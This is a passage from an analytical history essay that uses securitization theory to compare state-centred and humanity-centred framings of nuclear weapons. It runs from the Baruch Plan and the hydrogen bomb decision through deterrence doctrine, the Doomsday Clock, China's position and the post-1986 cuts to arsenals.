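Physical control would move in a similar order, from raw materials to factories to explosives. Oppenheimer and his fellow consultants stressed that once governments had negotiated the timetable, it would commit the United States to a minimum rate of disclosure. They also conceded in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that the American monopoly would end sooner under the plan, though they thought it would end anyway. They expected nearly all of the country's special advantages to be gone by the time the Authority was fully operating.

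But they set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. Acheson's committee emphasized in a covering letter that the plan did not require a halt when the government proposed it, or even when the Authority began work. The American government would decide when to stop, based on its own security. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, was among those who signed the letter. He had told Congress in January that there were only two choices, an enforceable world agreement to outlaw atomic weapons or "exclusive supremacy" for the United States and its dependable allies.

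Both framings appear in the same document. Byrnes had asked for safeguards "necessary to protect this Government", while the consultants wrote of "protecting mankind from the evils of atomic warfare". The consultants saw no contradiction, since a world without atomic bombs would also be safer for Americans. The conflict lay in the transition, when for some years the Soviet Union would have had to give up its own bomb programme while the United States kept its bombs and possibly made more.

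Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why such a radical plan got a serious hearing. Many people expected any future war to destroy whole cities, and they had just lived through a war that ordinary politics had failed to prevent. Governments were already founding new international institutions. Atomic scientists had great prestige and mostly supported the report. Their organizations also helped to start the later disarmament campaigns.

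### What Baruch changed

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson–Lilienthal report and rewrote important parts of it. In his speech to the commission on 14 June 1946, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he addressed the delegates as "My Fellow Citizens of the World" and told them to choose "World Peace or World Destruction". Although he spoke for a government, Baruch named humankind as the referent object as plainly as anyone did in these years.

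Baruch's terms were tougher than the consultants', which had relied mainly on openness and cooperation. He demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which might include atomic attack. His plan also left mining and refining to private industry, so the Authority would own less and inspect more.

Each of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto its decisions, but Baruch's best-known change would have removed that veto over atomic matters. The United States would have lost its veto too, so on paper the clause fits the humanity-centred framing well. The Soviet Union had more to lose, however, because it could expect to be outvoted by the United States and its allies, who dominated the Council. The physicist D. V. Skobel'tsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, thought that any international controlling body would in reality probably be American.

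Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and the Secretary of Commerce, Henry Wallace, considered the fight over the veto pointless. They argued that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, and could do so without the Council's permission. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that Baruch may also have left himself little room to compromise by making so much of the veto in public.

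The order of steps in Baruch's plan was probably a bigger obstacle. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States had disclosed anything comparable. Wallace told Truman that the Soviets' only two cards were American ignorance of their uranium deposits and of their scientific progress, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could have learned what they wanted in the early stages and then withdrawn, having given up little.

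Atomic punishment on behalf of mankind is hard to place in either framing. Some people outside government went further during the American monopoly. The philosopher Bertrand Russell called for the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with war as part of a plan for world peace, and in 1949 the military analyst George Fielding Eliot proposed that Moscow accept the Baruch Plan or suffer atomic attacks on its nuclear plants. Their stated goal was international control, but one state would have imposed it on another. The humanity-centred remedy is joint restraint, which excludes an ultimatum backed by a national arsenal, even when the person making it sincerely fears for the species.

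### The Soviet counter-proposal and the vote

Andrei Gromyko answered for the Soviet Union on 19 June, five days after Baruch's speech. As Zaidi and Dafoe describe his plan, states would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. A violation would be a "crime against humanity", but each country would set the penalties in its own laws. The Security Council would keep its veto and oversee two committees, one to exchange atomic information and the other to check that states complied.

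| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | International ownership | Private industry, under licence and inspection | No international ownership |
| American bombs | Handover at the end of the stages | Disposal only after controls were in place | Destruction within three months |
| Punishment | Little emphasis | Swift international sanctions | National laws |
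| Security Council veto | No change proposed | No veto on atomic matters | Veto kept |

Gromyko also spoke in the name of humanity and treated the weapon itself as the threat. But under his plan, only the United States, his country's rival, would have had to give up weapons at once, and the Soviet Union would have given up very little sovereignty. Gromyko reversed the order of the American plan, in which the United States would disarm last. Summerscales reports that the United States feared any country could keep building bombs in secret if disarmament came before verification.

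Neither government changed its position much in the following months. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* dates the vote on Baruch's proposal to 31 December 1946. Ten members of the commission voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviets' stated objection was that the proposal did not prohibit the bomb, but *The Manhattan Project* attributes their abstention to Moscow's unwillingness to give up its veto. The proposal failed despite the majority because the commission reported to the Security Council, as the Soviets had insisted, and other governments understood the abstentions as an effective veto. The United States and the Soviet Union had both continued their atomic programmes throughout the talks.

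### Whether either side meant to accept control

Historians mostly accept that the Acheson–Lilienthal report was a sincere proposal, but they disagree about the officials who took it over. In the view that Zaidi and Dafoe find most common, Baruch and his team thought they had offered all that the United States safely could. If the Soviets refused, they were content to keep a lead in atomic weapons that they expected to last for decades. Shane Maddock is harsher and argues that Baruch designed the plan as an "obvious propaganda ploy". Gregg Herken emphasizes Baruch's vanity and hawkish views.

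Truman's views are harder to determine. He was interested enough to let his government make a proposal. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko think he began his presidency more open to cooperation with the Soviets than Roosevelt had been at the end of his. By mid-1946, after a Soviet spy scandal and disputes over Iran and Turkey, he no longer believed concessions would work. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that from then on his administration negotiated only for propaganda.

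Historians disagree less about Stalin. They generally think that he would have rejected any form of international control, because he had committed himself fully to a Soviet bomb after August 1945 and opposed foreign inspection. They also read Gromyko's plan as propaganda, and perhaps as a way of learning more about the American programme. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. This is a late recollection from an interested party, but it agrees with what the Soviet government did.

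Soviet documents show that the Soviet leaders took the negotiations seriously. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* introduces a collection of papers that show Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, paying close attention to their position at the United Nations without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or desirable. Summerscales adds that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the Acheson–Lilienthal report before rejecting Baruch's version. The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating towards the United States.

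Zaidi and Dafoe think better diplomacy would probably not have been enough, because any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have shown it where to bomb the Soviet programme. Sears also looks beyond the individual negotiators to great-power rivalry. Oppenheimer put more of the responsibility on his own government. He called the Baruch Plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement" and criticized American leaders for relying on United Nations forums instead of approaching the Soviets directly at the highest level.

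The United States never formally offered the Soviet Union the bargain Stimson had described, in which American production would stop as soon as the others agreed to stop theirs. Stalin would probably have refused it too, since he wanted a bomb and distrusted inspectors. But the offer he turned down would have left the United States as the only nuclear power during the transition, so his refusal does not show how he would have answered Stimson.

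## The bomb as protection for the state: deterrence as securitization

After the talks on international control failed, the American and Soviet governments kept building bombs and had to explain to their citizens what the bombs were for. They relied mainly on the state-centred framing, in which a rival state is the threat and national strength is the answer. Sears calls this "national securitization". A leader who uses it can accept that nuclear war would be a catastrophe and cite that as an argument for having the weapons, because an enemy who expects destruction in return has a strong reason not to attack.

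### How mutual destruction became a national strategy

The reasoning runs through five steps:

1. The rival replaces the weapon as the source of danger.
2. The nation, usually together with its allies, replaces humanity as the referent object. In their declared policies, as Considine (2025) notes in *Thinking through and beyond survival in a nuclear age*, the United States and France reserve nuclear weapons for the defence of "vital interests", while Britain speaks of its "way of life".
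3. The power to destroy in reply becomes the remedy. No defence can stop every bomber or missile, so the government tries to make an attack pointless.
4. Exceptional arrangements become routine. Retaliation has to be ready at every moment, so the secrecy, the crews on alert and the leader's personal authority to launch continue through peacetime with no date for ending them.
5. Humanity's survival returns as a by-product. If neither side dares to attack, there is no nuclear war, and everybody else is safe too.

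The last step lets the minister answer the scientist. She can agree that a nuclear war would endanger all humankind and say that her missiles are preventing one. Winston Churchill made this argument in the House of Commons in 1955, predicting that survival would be "the twin brother of annihilation".

### What deterrence asks an audience to accept

Theorists of deterrence usually start with two hostile states and ask what makes a threat credible. Amir Lupovici's *Toward a Securitization Theory of Deterrence* (2019) instead examines how states come to adopt the strategy in the first place. He argues that deterrence is itself a securitizing move. A government that relies on it presents some danger as a threat to the country's existence, and this makes the strategy legitimate.

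Nuclear deterrence needs a great deal of legitimacy. *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity's Survival*, a 2025 conference paper by Rhys Lewis-Jones, quotes Lupovici, who points out that deterrence involves two extraordinary measures. A government threatens its opponent with annihilation, and it exposes its own population to the same threat. The second measure is easy to overlook because it requires no decree. Citizens who accept deterrence agree to live as targets, which they would hardly do unless they believed the alternative was worse.

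Lupovici also holds that the state making a deterrent threat, the state it is meant to restrain and various third parties all make securitizing moves that affect one another. *Securitization, Deterrence, and Extended Deterrence by Denial*, a later article on the war in Ukraine, traces five such connected moves. For example, Russia described the West and Ukraine as a threat to justify the invasion, and Ukraine responded with its own securitizing move to obtain military aid from abroad.

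Lupovici adds that a threat to deterrence can itself become a political tool. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, although the United States was ahead. They were asking voters to fear losing the deterrent, and only indirectly an attack. Once an audience accepts that its survival depends on the deterrent, it can see almost any weakness in the arsenal as a danger to the nation.

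This account explains how governments justify deterrence better than it explains why the justification succeeds, because people who speak for humanity can make the same kind of claim. In the winter of 1949, American officials had to choose between the claim made for the state and the one made for humanity.

### The decision on the hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1950

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, earlier than most American officials had expected. In his history *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, York, a physicist who had directed an American weapons laboratory, places the test among other events that alarmed the West. A coup had brought Czechoslovakia under Moscow's control, Soviet forces had blockaded Berlin, and the Chinese communists had captured Peking.

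One possible response was the "super", or hydrogen bomb. An ordinary atomic bomb would ignite deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen, in a thermonuclear reaction. Designers could make the explosion as large as they liked by adding more deuterium.

The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the American nuclear programme, asked its scientific advisers whether to make an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, or "super". David Lilienthal, who chaired the commission, and Robert Oppenheimer, who chaired the advisers, had both worked on the 1946 plan for international control. The General Advisory Committee (1949) met on 29 and 30 October and gave a concentrated effort a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. It estimated that an aircraft could carry a super hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs, and that a ship could carry one with no technical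 limit on the damage.

None of the eight members present endorsed the project. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, wrote that its "extreme dangers to mankind" wholly outweighed any military advantage. They feared that radioactivity from even a few explosions could have worldwide effects, thought the super might become "a weapon of genocide", and said nobody should ever produce one. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon's very existence "a danger to humanity as a whole".

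The majority wanted the United States to renounce the super unconditionally and so set an example. Fermi and Rabi instead wanted Washington to invite other countries to join in a pledge not to build it. They thought such a pledge could work without inspectors, because other governments would very probably detect a test from a distance. Their proposal therefore avoided much of the 1946 quarrel between the United States and the Soviet Union over inspection, though a government could still have worked on a design in secret and tested it later.

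Neither group proposed giving up deterrence, and both wrote that if the Soviet Union used a super, the United States could retaliate with its stock of atomic bombs. The same report urged the commission to study ways of making more bomb material and to intensify work on battlefield atomic weapons. The advisers applied the humanity-centred framing only to the super and kept the state-centred framing for the existing arsenal.

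The commissioners disagreed. In the Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949), a memorandum for President Truman, Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth advised against developing the weapon. Lilienthal thought that Americans already overvalued atomic weapons as a cheap way of "maintaining peace by deterrent", and that the super would deepen this illusion. Smyth argued that the Soviet bomb had made the Baruch Plan obsolete and that new negotiations were worth trying. He also pointed out that a decision against the weapon would be easier to reverse than one to develop it at full speed.

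Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach Moscow through secret channels first and to build the weapon if that failed. Dean warned that renouncing it would hand the Soviet Union "a potential monopoly" and might shake the confidence of Western European allies. He thought the Soviets might hesitate to start a war if they knew that one American weapon could obliterate Moscow.

Others pressed the case harder. Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, wrote that "a government of atheists" was unlikely to give up the hydrogen bomb on moral grounds. Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reported their view that military considerations "decisively outweigh" the social, psychological and moral objections, and that American restraint would not stop anyone else. Senator Brien McMahon, the head of Congress's atomic energy committee, told Truman that nobody could exaggerate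 the depth of the crisis.

The opponents agreed with more of this than their language suggests. Oppenheimer's majority did not expect an American super to dissuade the Soviets from building one, and the Joint Chiefs did not expect American restraint to dissuade them either. They disagreed about whether the United States would need a super if the Soviets had one. The purely military case for building it was fairly weak. All five commissioners accepted that by 1956 supers might not let the United States destroy a much larger area in retaliation than continued production of atomic bombs would. They also accepted that the country might be more vulnerable than Russia to a bomb that arrived by sea. Dean's argument relied on how Americans, their allies and the Kremlin would react to a Soviet monopoly. A shared belief that falling behind would be fatal could make the super politically important even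 if it added little to the area the United States could destroy.

The opponents of the super also wanted a wider audience. The advisers recommended declassifying enough information for a public statement, and the three commissioners who agreed with them wanted Truman to explain his decision to the country. The Joint Chiefs wanted every decision about the weapon kept secret. In practice Truman was the enabling audience. A special committee of Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson advised him, and he announced his choice on 31 January 1950.

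Truman (1950), in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, began with his duty to ensure that the country could defend itself "against any possible aggressor". He had therefore told the commission to "continue its work" on every kind of atomic weapon, the hydrogen bomb among them, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. The nation was the referent object, an aggressor was the threat, and the weapon was part of the remedy. Truman kept international control as a goal but deferred it, and he did not mention the danger to mankind. He also used the word "continue", which presented the most contested weapons decision since 1945 as the next stage of existing work.

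Truman had approved only a programme to find out whether the super was feasible. The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, the result of a policy review he ordered the same day, quotes advisers who had asked whether such a programme would prejudge "the more fundamental decisions". It seems to have done so. In August, according to Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950), the laboratory still could not say whether any thermonuclear weapon was feasible or economically sensible, but work went on. Truman had left the programme's scale and pace to the commission and the Defense Department, and the acting Secretary of Defense, Foster, later asked in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program* for a fresh look at the level of effort because recent technical progress had been so significant. Earlier officials had debated whether to build the weapon, and their successors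 were now discussing how fast to build it. One recipient of Foster's memorandum was Gordon Dean, who had replaced Lilienthal as chairman of the commission.

Opposition to the weapon became risky. At Oppenheimer's security hearing in 1954, after which he lost access to secret work, a questioner reminded him of the sentence saying that nobody should ever produce a super bomb. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* prints the exchange, in which Oppenheimer conceded that the majority had opposed the whole programme and not just a rushed version. The hearing treated advice he had given in the name of mankind as evidence about his loyalty to the state, though it also dealt with his past communist associations and so was not simply a punishment for that advice. York later judged that the advisers had been basically right.

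### McNamara's standard of destruction

The United States tested a thermonuclear device in 1952 and the Soviet Union in 1953. Considine cites figures showing that the American stockpile grew from 832 weapons in 1952 to 12,305 in 1959. President Eisenhower favoured nuclear weapons partly because they cost less than matching the Soviet army. He also understood the consequences of using them, and wanted to know what would be left of either country after the first 72 hours.

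It is hard to say when an arsenal meant to frighten an enemy is large enough. Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in 1961, tried to settle this with a numerical standard he called *assured destruction*, the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on the Soviet Union even after absorbing a surprise attack. Early in 1965 he told Congress that being able to destroy a quarter to a third of the Soviet population and about two-thirds of Soviet industry would be enough. By 1968 he had lowered the figures to between a fifth and a quarter of the population and half of industry. The Soviet Union had about 230 million people in 1965, so meeting the earlier standard meant being able to kill roughly 58 to 77 million people.

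McNamara could not have learned from the Soviets how many deaths they would find unacceptable, so his analysts based the standard for unacceptable damage on the distribution of Soviet cities and the cost of American missiles. They looked for the point at which additional warheads stopped making much difference. They calculated that 400 one-megaton warheads reaching their targets would kill about 30 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy about three-quarters of Soviet industry. Another 400 would raise the deaths to about 39 per cent but add almost nothing to the industrial damage, because the large cities would already have been destroyed.

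Monstrous as this standard sounds, McNamara also used it as grounds to refuse the armed services' repeated requests for more missiles and bombers. The standard guided purchases more than war plans, which still included many military targets. The moral problem of threatening mass killing remained, but it no longer came up each year, because officials could settle the budget by asking whether the force met the standard.

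McNamara's criteria contained no figure for deaths outside the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer had compared the two superpowers to scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life. Considine objects that the effects of a thermonuclear war would have reached countries that had no part in the quarrel, so a description of annihilation that counts only the great powers is incomplete.

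### Securitization without speeches

Truman had to announce a decision in 1950, but a modern president can maintain an arsenal for a full term without arguing that the country needs one. Lewis-Jones argues that states now securitize deterrence "silently". He draws on an observation in the Copenhagen School's 1998 book that some securitizations become so firmly institutionalized that nobody has to justify them. The theorist Lene Hansen adds that institutionalization also makes them harder to undo, because opponents have no recent claim to dispute.

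The weapons help maintain the silence. Wæver describes nuclear deterrence as a set of imagined scenarios that became real when governments installed weapons partly based on them. Leaders then had to respond to what the other side's weapons could do, largely regardless of how well the two governments got along. Relations between the United States and Russia improved greatly after the Cold War, but each country still had an arsenal that could destroy the other and planned accordingly.

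Some of the same reasoning appears in international law. In 1996 the International Court of Justice said it could not conclude whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful when "the very survival of a State would be at stake". Considine reads this as the logic of survival through annihilation entering the law. The state is the referent object of the exception the judges left open, although they did not endorse nuclear use.

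Silent securitization is hard to demonstrate. If it requires no speeches, scholars have to infer it from secrecy, alert forces and launch authority. But legislatures also vote on nuclear budgets and parties argue about them, which looks like ordinary politics. Lewis-Jones insists that deterrence remains securitized even where speakers have normalized it, because standing preparation for nuclear war is about as extreme as anything a state does short of war. That argument is reasonable for launch arrangements but less convincing for a routine vote on a submarine contract.

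The silence also ends in a crisis. Lewis-Jones calls it *securitization depth* when talk of existential threats fills a society and its leaders move closer to nuclear use. He sees signs of it in Russia since 2022, where officials have repeatedly made nuclear threats and a writer in a Defence Ministry journal described the fighting in Ukraine as part of a global war with Western civilization. He says NATO governments have also come to treat Russia as an existential threat while accepting more nuclear risk.

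Lewis-Jones's main argument concerns the opponents of deterrence. Many disarmament campaigns try to *devalue* or *delegitimize* nuclear weapons, so that governments see them as less useful or less acceptable. He classes this as an attempt to desecuritize deterrence, and objects that a government might value its warheads less and still keep them for an extreme emergency. He wants a rival securitization in which the danger to humankind overwhelms the case for deterrence and governments replace the whole system, perhaps by placing thermonuclear weapons under the United Nations Security Council.

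The distinction between calming one fear and mobilizing another is useful because the two strategies call for different speeches and policies. Lewis-Jones's remedy is less persuasive, because the Security Council's permanent members are nuclear powers whose rivalry sustains deterrence. He admits that the new authority would at first look like a hegemonic power with a monopoly on nuclear force.

He also contrasts the "real-physical" threat of annihilation with merely "symbolic" threats to the state. This contrast fits the attacks of September 2001, which never endangered the existence of the American people, but it fits a rival's nuclear arsenal less well, because an arsenal can physically destroy the nation. The minister who fears enemy warheads therefore fears a real danger, and her disagreement with the scientist is about the remedy.

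### Does deterrence protect humanity?

The fifth step in the state-centred reasoning is also the hardest test of the division between the two framings, because a person who cares only about humankind might want to keep nuclear weapons if they prevent wars that would kill tens of millions of people. Considine describes one camp that sees survival as coming "thanks to nuclear weapons" and another that seeks survival "from nuclear weapons".

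The historical case for deterrence is serious. The great powers fought two world wars between 1914 and 1945. Over the next four decades, the United States and the Soviet Union armed opposite sides in wars around the world and went through crises over Berlin and Cuba, but never fought a general war against each other. The historian John Lewis Gaddis called this period the "long peace". The theorist Kenneth Waltz argued that nuclear weapons make leaders cautious because even a likely victor could lose its cities. Bernard Brodie, one of the first nuclear strategists, thought a total nuclear war would destroy even the values a country might fight it to defend, such as personal freedom.

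Supporters also point out that abolition would not remove the knowledge of how to build a bomb. Two disarmed rivals in a crisis might race to rearm, and the one that finished first would be tempted to strike. Lewis-Jones accepts that a failed attempt at disarmament could be highly destabilizing.

The war in Ukraine shows why this evidence is hard to judge. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review* describes how Russia used nuclear references to deter NATO from intervening directly and to limit Western military aid. Someone who fears a great-power war can credit deterrence with keeping the war from spreading. But the same threats helped protect an invader from outside intervention, and nuclear powers can stay at peace with each other while many people are killed elsewhere. CSIS's *The Two Sides of Deterrence in Ukraine* accepts that the invasion was both a triumph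 and a failure of deterrence.

The absence of a third world war is also a single case with several possible causes, including memories of the second, the division of Europe into settled blocs, and luck. But the best reply to the nuclear-peace argument is that even if deterrence has prevented wars, it would make any great-power war that did occur much worse, and anyone concerned with humanity has to weigh both effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without nuclear weapons there would be a 2 per cent chance each year of a war that killed 50 million people. The average toll would be one million deaths a year. If deterrence cut the chance to 0.2 per cent but the war would kill five billion, it would prevent nine wars out of ten, yet the average toll would rise to ten million deaths a year.

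On those numbers, deterrence would have to make war more than a hundred times less likely to save lives on average, and nobody knows whether it does. Small yearly risks also add up, and an average doesn't capture what would be lost if civilization never recovered. Humanity recovered from both world wars, but Lewis-Jones cites research by Seth Baum and colleagues warning that survivors of a global catastrophe might not manage to rebuild industry.

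The two framings differ most clearly after deterrence has failed. Once enemy missiles have landed, retaliation cannot save the cities they hit, and it would kill millions more people and further damage the rest of the world. A commander who put humankind first would have strong reasons not to fire. Lewis-Jones calls nuclear retaliation a failure to securitize humanity for this reason. A defender of deterrence can answer that making the threat may protect humanity even though carrying it out would not. This position is coherent but doesn't fit neatly into either framing, because its referent object is humankind and its remedy is a national arsenal.

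Somebody who sincerely believed that nuclear deterrence protects humanity would want the smallest arsenal that could deter an attack, and if possible one too small to endanger the rest of the world. They would also want the rival to have a secure force, because the peace depends on both sides being afraid. Few governments have told their citizens to welcome an enemy's ability to destroy them. McNamara's analysts found little to gain from more than about 400 large warheads reaching their targets, though the United States needed some extra weapons to allow for losses in a first strike. The American stockpile peaked at more than 31,000 in 1967, while McNamara was still in office.

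## How far the humanity-centred framing succeeded after 1946

The United States now has fewer than a fifth as many warheads as it had in 1967, and no country has used one in war since 1945. But every state that had the bomb in 1967 still has it, and since February 2026 no treaty has limited the two largest arsenals. Whether this record is a success for the humanity-centred framing depends on what the framing was supposed to achieve.

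### Four tests of success

Sears uses the term *macrosecuritization failure* for cases where people call for extraordinary action against a threat to humanity and states take none. He judges the outcome only by what states do. But as Vuori points out, the leader of a protest movement may convince thousands of people without changing what any official is permitted to do. Governments also take security measures that nobody has justified as a matter of survival, so a disarmament treaty isn't proof that fear for humanity produced it.

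Four tests keep these questions apart:

- **Voice:** somebody presented nuclear weapons as a threat to humankind's survival and called for joint restraint.
- **Belief:** the audiences that mattered, including governments, accepted this description.
- **Action:** states took measures because of it.
- **Sacrifice:** the measures overrode a national advantage that the state wanted to keep.

The sacrifice test is needed because a government that protects humanity only when doing so requires no sacrifice behaves just like a government that never thinks about humanity.

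### The Doomsday Clock

Researchers from the Chicago laboratory that produced the Franck Report founded the magazine *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945. Two years later they put a clock on its cover, set at seven minutes to midnight, with midnight standing for catastrophe. The *Bulletin* has reset the clock whenever it judged the danger had changed. After the first Soviet test in 1949, it moved the hands to three minutes to midnight, and in 1953, after both superpowers had tested thermonuclear devices, it moved them to two.

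*A Timely Prophet?* (Vuori 2010) treats resets of the Doomsday Clock as securitizing and desecuritizing moves with a global referent object. The *Bulletin* declares an emergency by moving the hand forward and signals that the danger has eased by moving it back. Vuori was answering calls for securitization scholars to study images as well as speeches. The Clock suits this purpose because it shows the usual plot of a securitizing move in one picture. Midnight is the point of no return, and the minutes before it are the time left to find a way out.

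The Clock easily passes the test of voice, since the *Bulletin* has repeated the warning for almost eighty years. It is harder to show that people believe the warning. Alexandra Bell, who heads the *Bulletin*, says in 404 Media's *The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight* that people clearly respond to the symbol, and she doubts that a plain statement by scientists would reach as many of them. But people can recognize the Clock from films and comic books without accepting what the *Bulletin* wants governments to do. The setting also cannot prove anything to a sceptic. The blogger platonicsurrealism, in *Eighty-Five Seconds*, calls it "a judgment dressed as a measurement". The hand did not move during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which ended before the *Bulletin* could react.

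It is hard to find a government decision made because of the Doomsday Clock. More often, government decisions have changed the Clock's setting. The *Bulletin* moved the hand back to 12 minutes to midnight after the test-ban treaty of 1963, and to 17 minutes in 1991 after the superpowers agreed to cut their long-range weapons. In January 2026 it moved the hand to 85 seconds, the closest to midnight so far, though the setting now also reflects climate change and other dangers. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired within weeks.

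This looks like failure if the *Bulletin* hoped to change policy directly, but Vuori notes that some securitizing moves aim only to put an issue on the agenda. The Clock has done that for decades, which is an achievement for an organization with no power over nuclear weapons.

### China's campaign against nuclear weapons

Governments do have such power, but Vuori searched some seventy years of Chinese leaders' statements, official policy and public protest without finding any attempt to present the bomb as a threat to humanity's survival. China might seem the nuclear-armed state most likely to have used its power on humanity's behalf, because it opposed nuclear weapons before it had any. When it tested its first bomb in 1964, it called for a world summit to abolish them and promised never to use them first.

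Chinese leaders named imperialism, rather than the bomb, as the threat, and Mao Zedong saw the bomb as one of imperialism's tools. He called it a "paper tiger" in 1946. At a conference in Moscow in 1957, he said that a nuclear war might at worst kill half of humankind, but that the other half would survive and the whole world would become socialist.

This made it possible to oppose nuclear weapons while building them. Premier Zhou Enlai explained China's programme by arguing that if the United States and the Soviet Union could bully other countries because they had the bomb and others didn't, a Chinese bomb would break their monopoly and bring general disarmament closer. He added that China needed "some quantity, some quality, and some varieties". Chinese diplomats still say that abolition would serve the common interests of humankind. Their argument defends humanity's interests against the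 strongest powers and doesn't depend on claiming that humanity might die out.

The Chinese state had practical reasons to avoid that claim. American officials hinted at using nuclear weapons against China during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, and for a long time China had no reliable means of retaliating. Mao's military strategy relied on the morale of a huge population, which he didn't want to frighten. In 1950 the Communist Party reported more than 200 million signatures, many of them fake, on a petition against the bomb, but the organizers shifted the emphasis from banning the weapon to opposing aggressive war. By the 1960s the authorities considered it reactionary to warn that a nuclear war would destroy the world, and so treated the humanity-centred framing itself as a danger to the state.

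Mao's speeches may therefore be poor evidence of what he believed. Soviet leaders were more openly afraid. Georgii Malenkov, one of Stalin's successors, warned of "the end of world civilization", and Vuori attributes his later dismissal to such defeatism. Nikita Khrushchev reportedly couldn't sleep until he had decided that nobody could ever use the weapons. Vuori judges that, after the Cuban missile crisis, leaders in both Washington and Moscow at times shared the anti-nuclear movement's view of the danger. They responded with safeguards against accidental war but kept their arsenals.

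China behaved with more restraint than either superpower. It kept a small arsenal, stored its warheads apart from its missiles and last tested a bomb in 1996. A government devoted to humanity's survival might have done much the same, but China's leaders wanted only enough weapons to resist threats and gain international standing. An outsider judging only by their actions could easily have attributed their restraint to the humanity-centred framing.

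That restraint is now weakening. Vuori finds that since 2009 Chinese officials have increasingly spoken of "strategic balance" and "strategic stability", as other nuclear powers do, and have come to treat their own weapons as normal. Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, cites a Pentagon projection that China will have 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade.

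### The test ban and the freeze

In democracies, campaigners could try to turn their fear into votes. In March 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific covered a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew later died. Scientists later found radioactive strontium in milk and in children's teeth thousands of miles from any test site. Opponents of testing could then point to contaminated food instead of asking people to imagine a future war.

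The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. This is probably the clearest case of governments acting partly because the public feared for people everywhere, although most of that fear was of poisoning rather than extinction.

The two superpowers gave up little, however. They could continue testing underground, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The ban also made it harder for other states to develop nuclear weapons. President Kennedy thought a Chinese bomb might create the most dangerous situation since the Second World War, and in 1963 he wanted nuclear weapons included in planning for possible action against China's programme. Vuori says China's progress hastened the treaty, and a Chinese newspaper had already complained that the treaty's purpose was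 to limit China's nuclear development. The treaty therefore meets the test of action but not the test of sacrifice.

In 1980 the American defence researcher Randall Forsberg proposed a nuclear freeze, under which both superpowers would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Close to a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982, and voters in most of the states that held referendums on a freeze supported it. The House of Representatives passed a weakened, non-binding resolution the following year. President Reagan opposed the freeze, and neither superpower adopted it. In Western Europe, larger protests failed to stop NATO from deploying new American missiles in late 1983.

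A large majority of Americans told pollsters they favoured a nuclear freeze, but support fell sharply when the question described a freeze that would leave the Soviet Union ahead. Many people evidently accepted that the danger was to humanity but, like their government, judged the freeze by its effect on their own country.

The movement later found support among former officials. In 2007 four American statesmen, including the former Secretaries of State Henry Kissinger and George Shultz, called for a world without nuclear weapons. Dalaqua quotes their argument that relying on the bomb for deterrence was becoming "increasingly hazardous and decreasingly effective". A defence minister could accept this argument without putting humankind first, because it concerns whether the weapons still protect the nation. Dalaqua concludes that alarm about human survival won activists "a loud voice in international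 military affairs", but not the abolition treaty they wanted. In 2017 states without nuclear weapons negotiated a treaty banning them, but no nuclear power has joined it.

### Why the arsenals shrank after 1986

Researchers usually estimate that the world's nuclear arsenal peaked in 1986 at about 70,000 warheads. The United States and Russia now have more than 5,000 each, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) puts their combined share at about 86 per cent of all warheads, which implies a world total of roughly 12,000, less than a fifth of the peak.

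Fear for humanity had some part in this. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, said that the survival of humankind mattered more than class struggle. In August 1985 he stopped Soviet nuclear tests for about eighteen months, although the United States continued its own. The 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl power station made him more worried about radiation. Reagan also disliked relying on deterrence, and in October 1986 he and Gorbachev discussed abolishing nuclear weapons before disagreeing over American missile defences.

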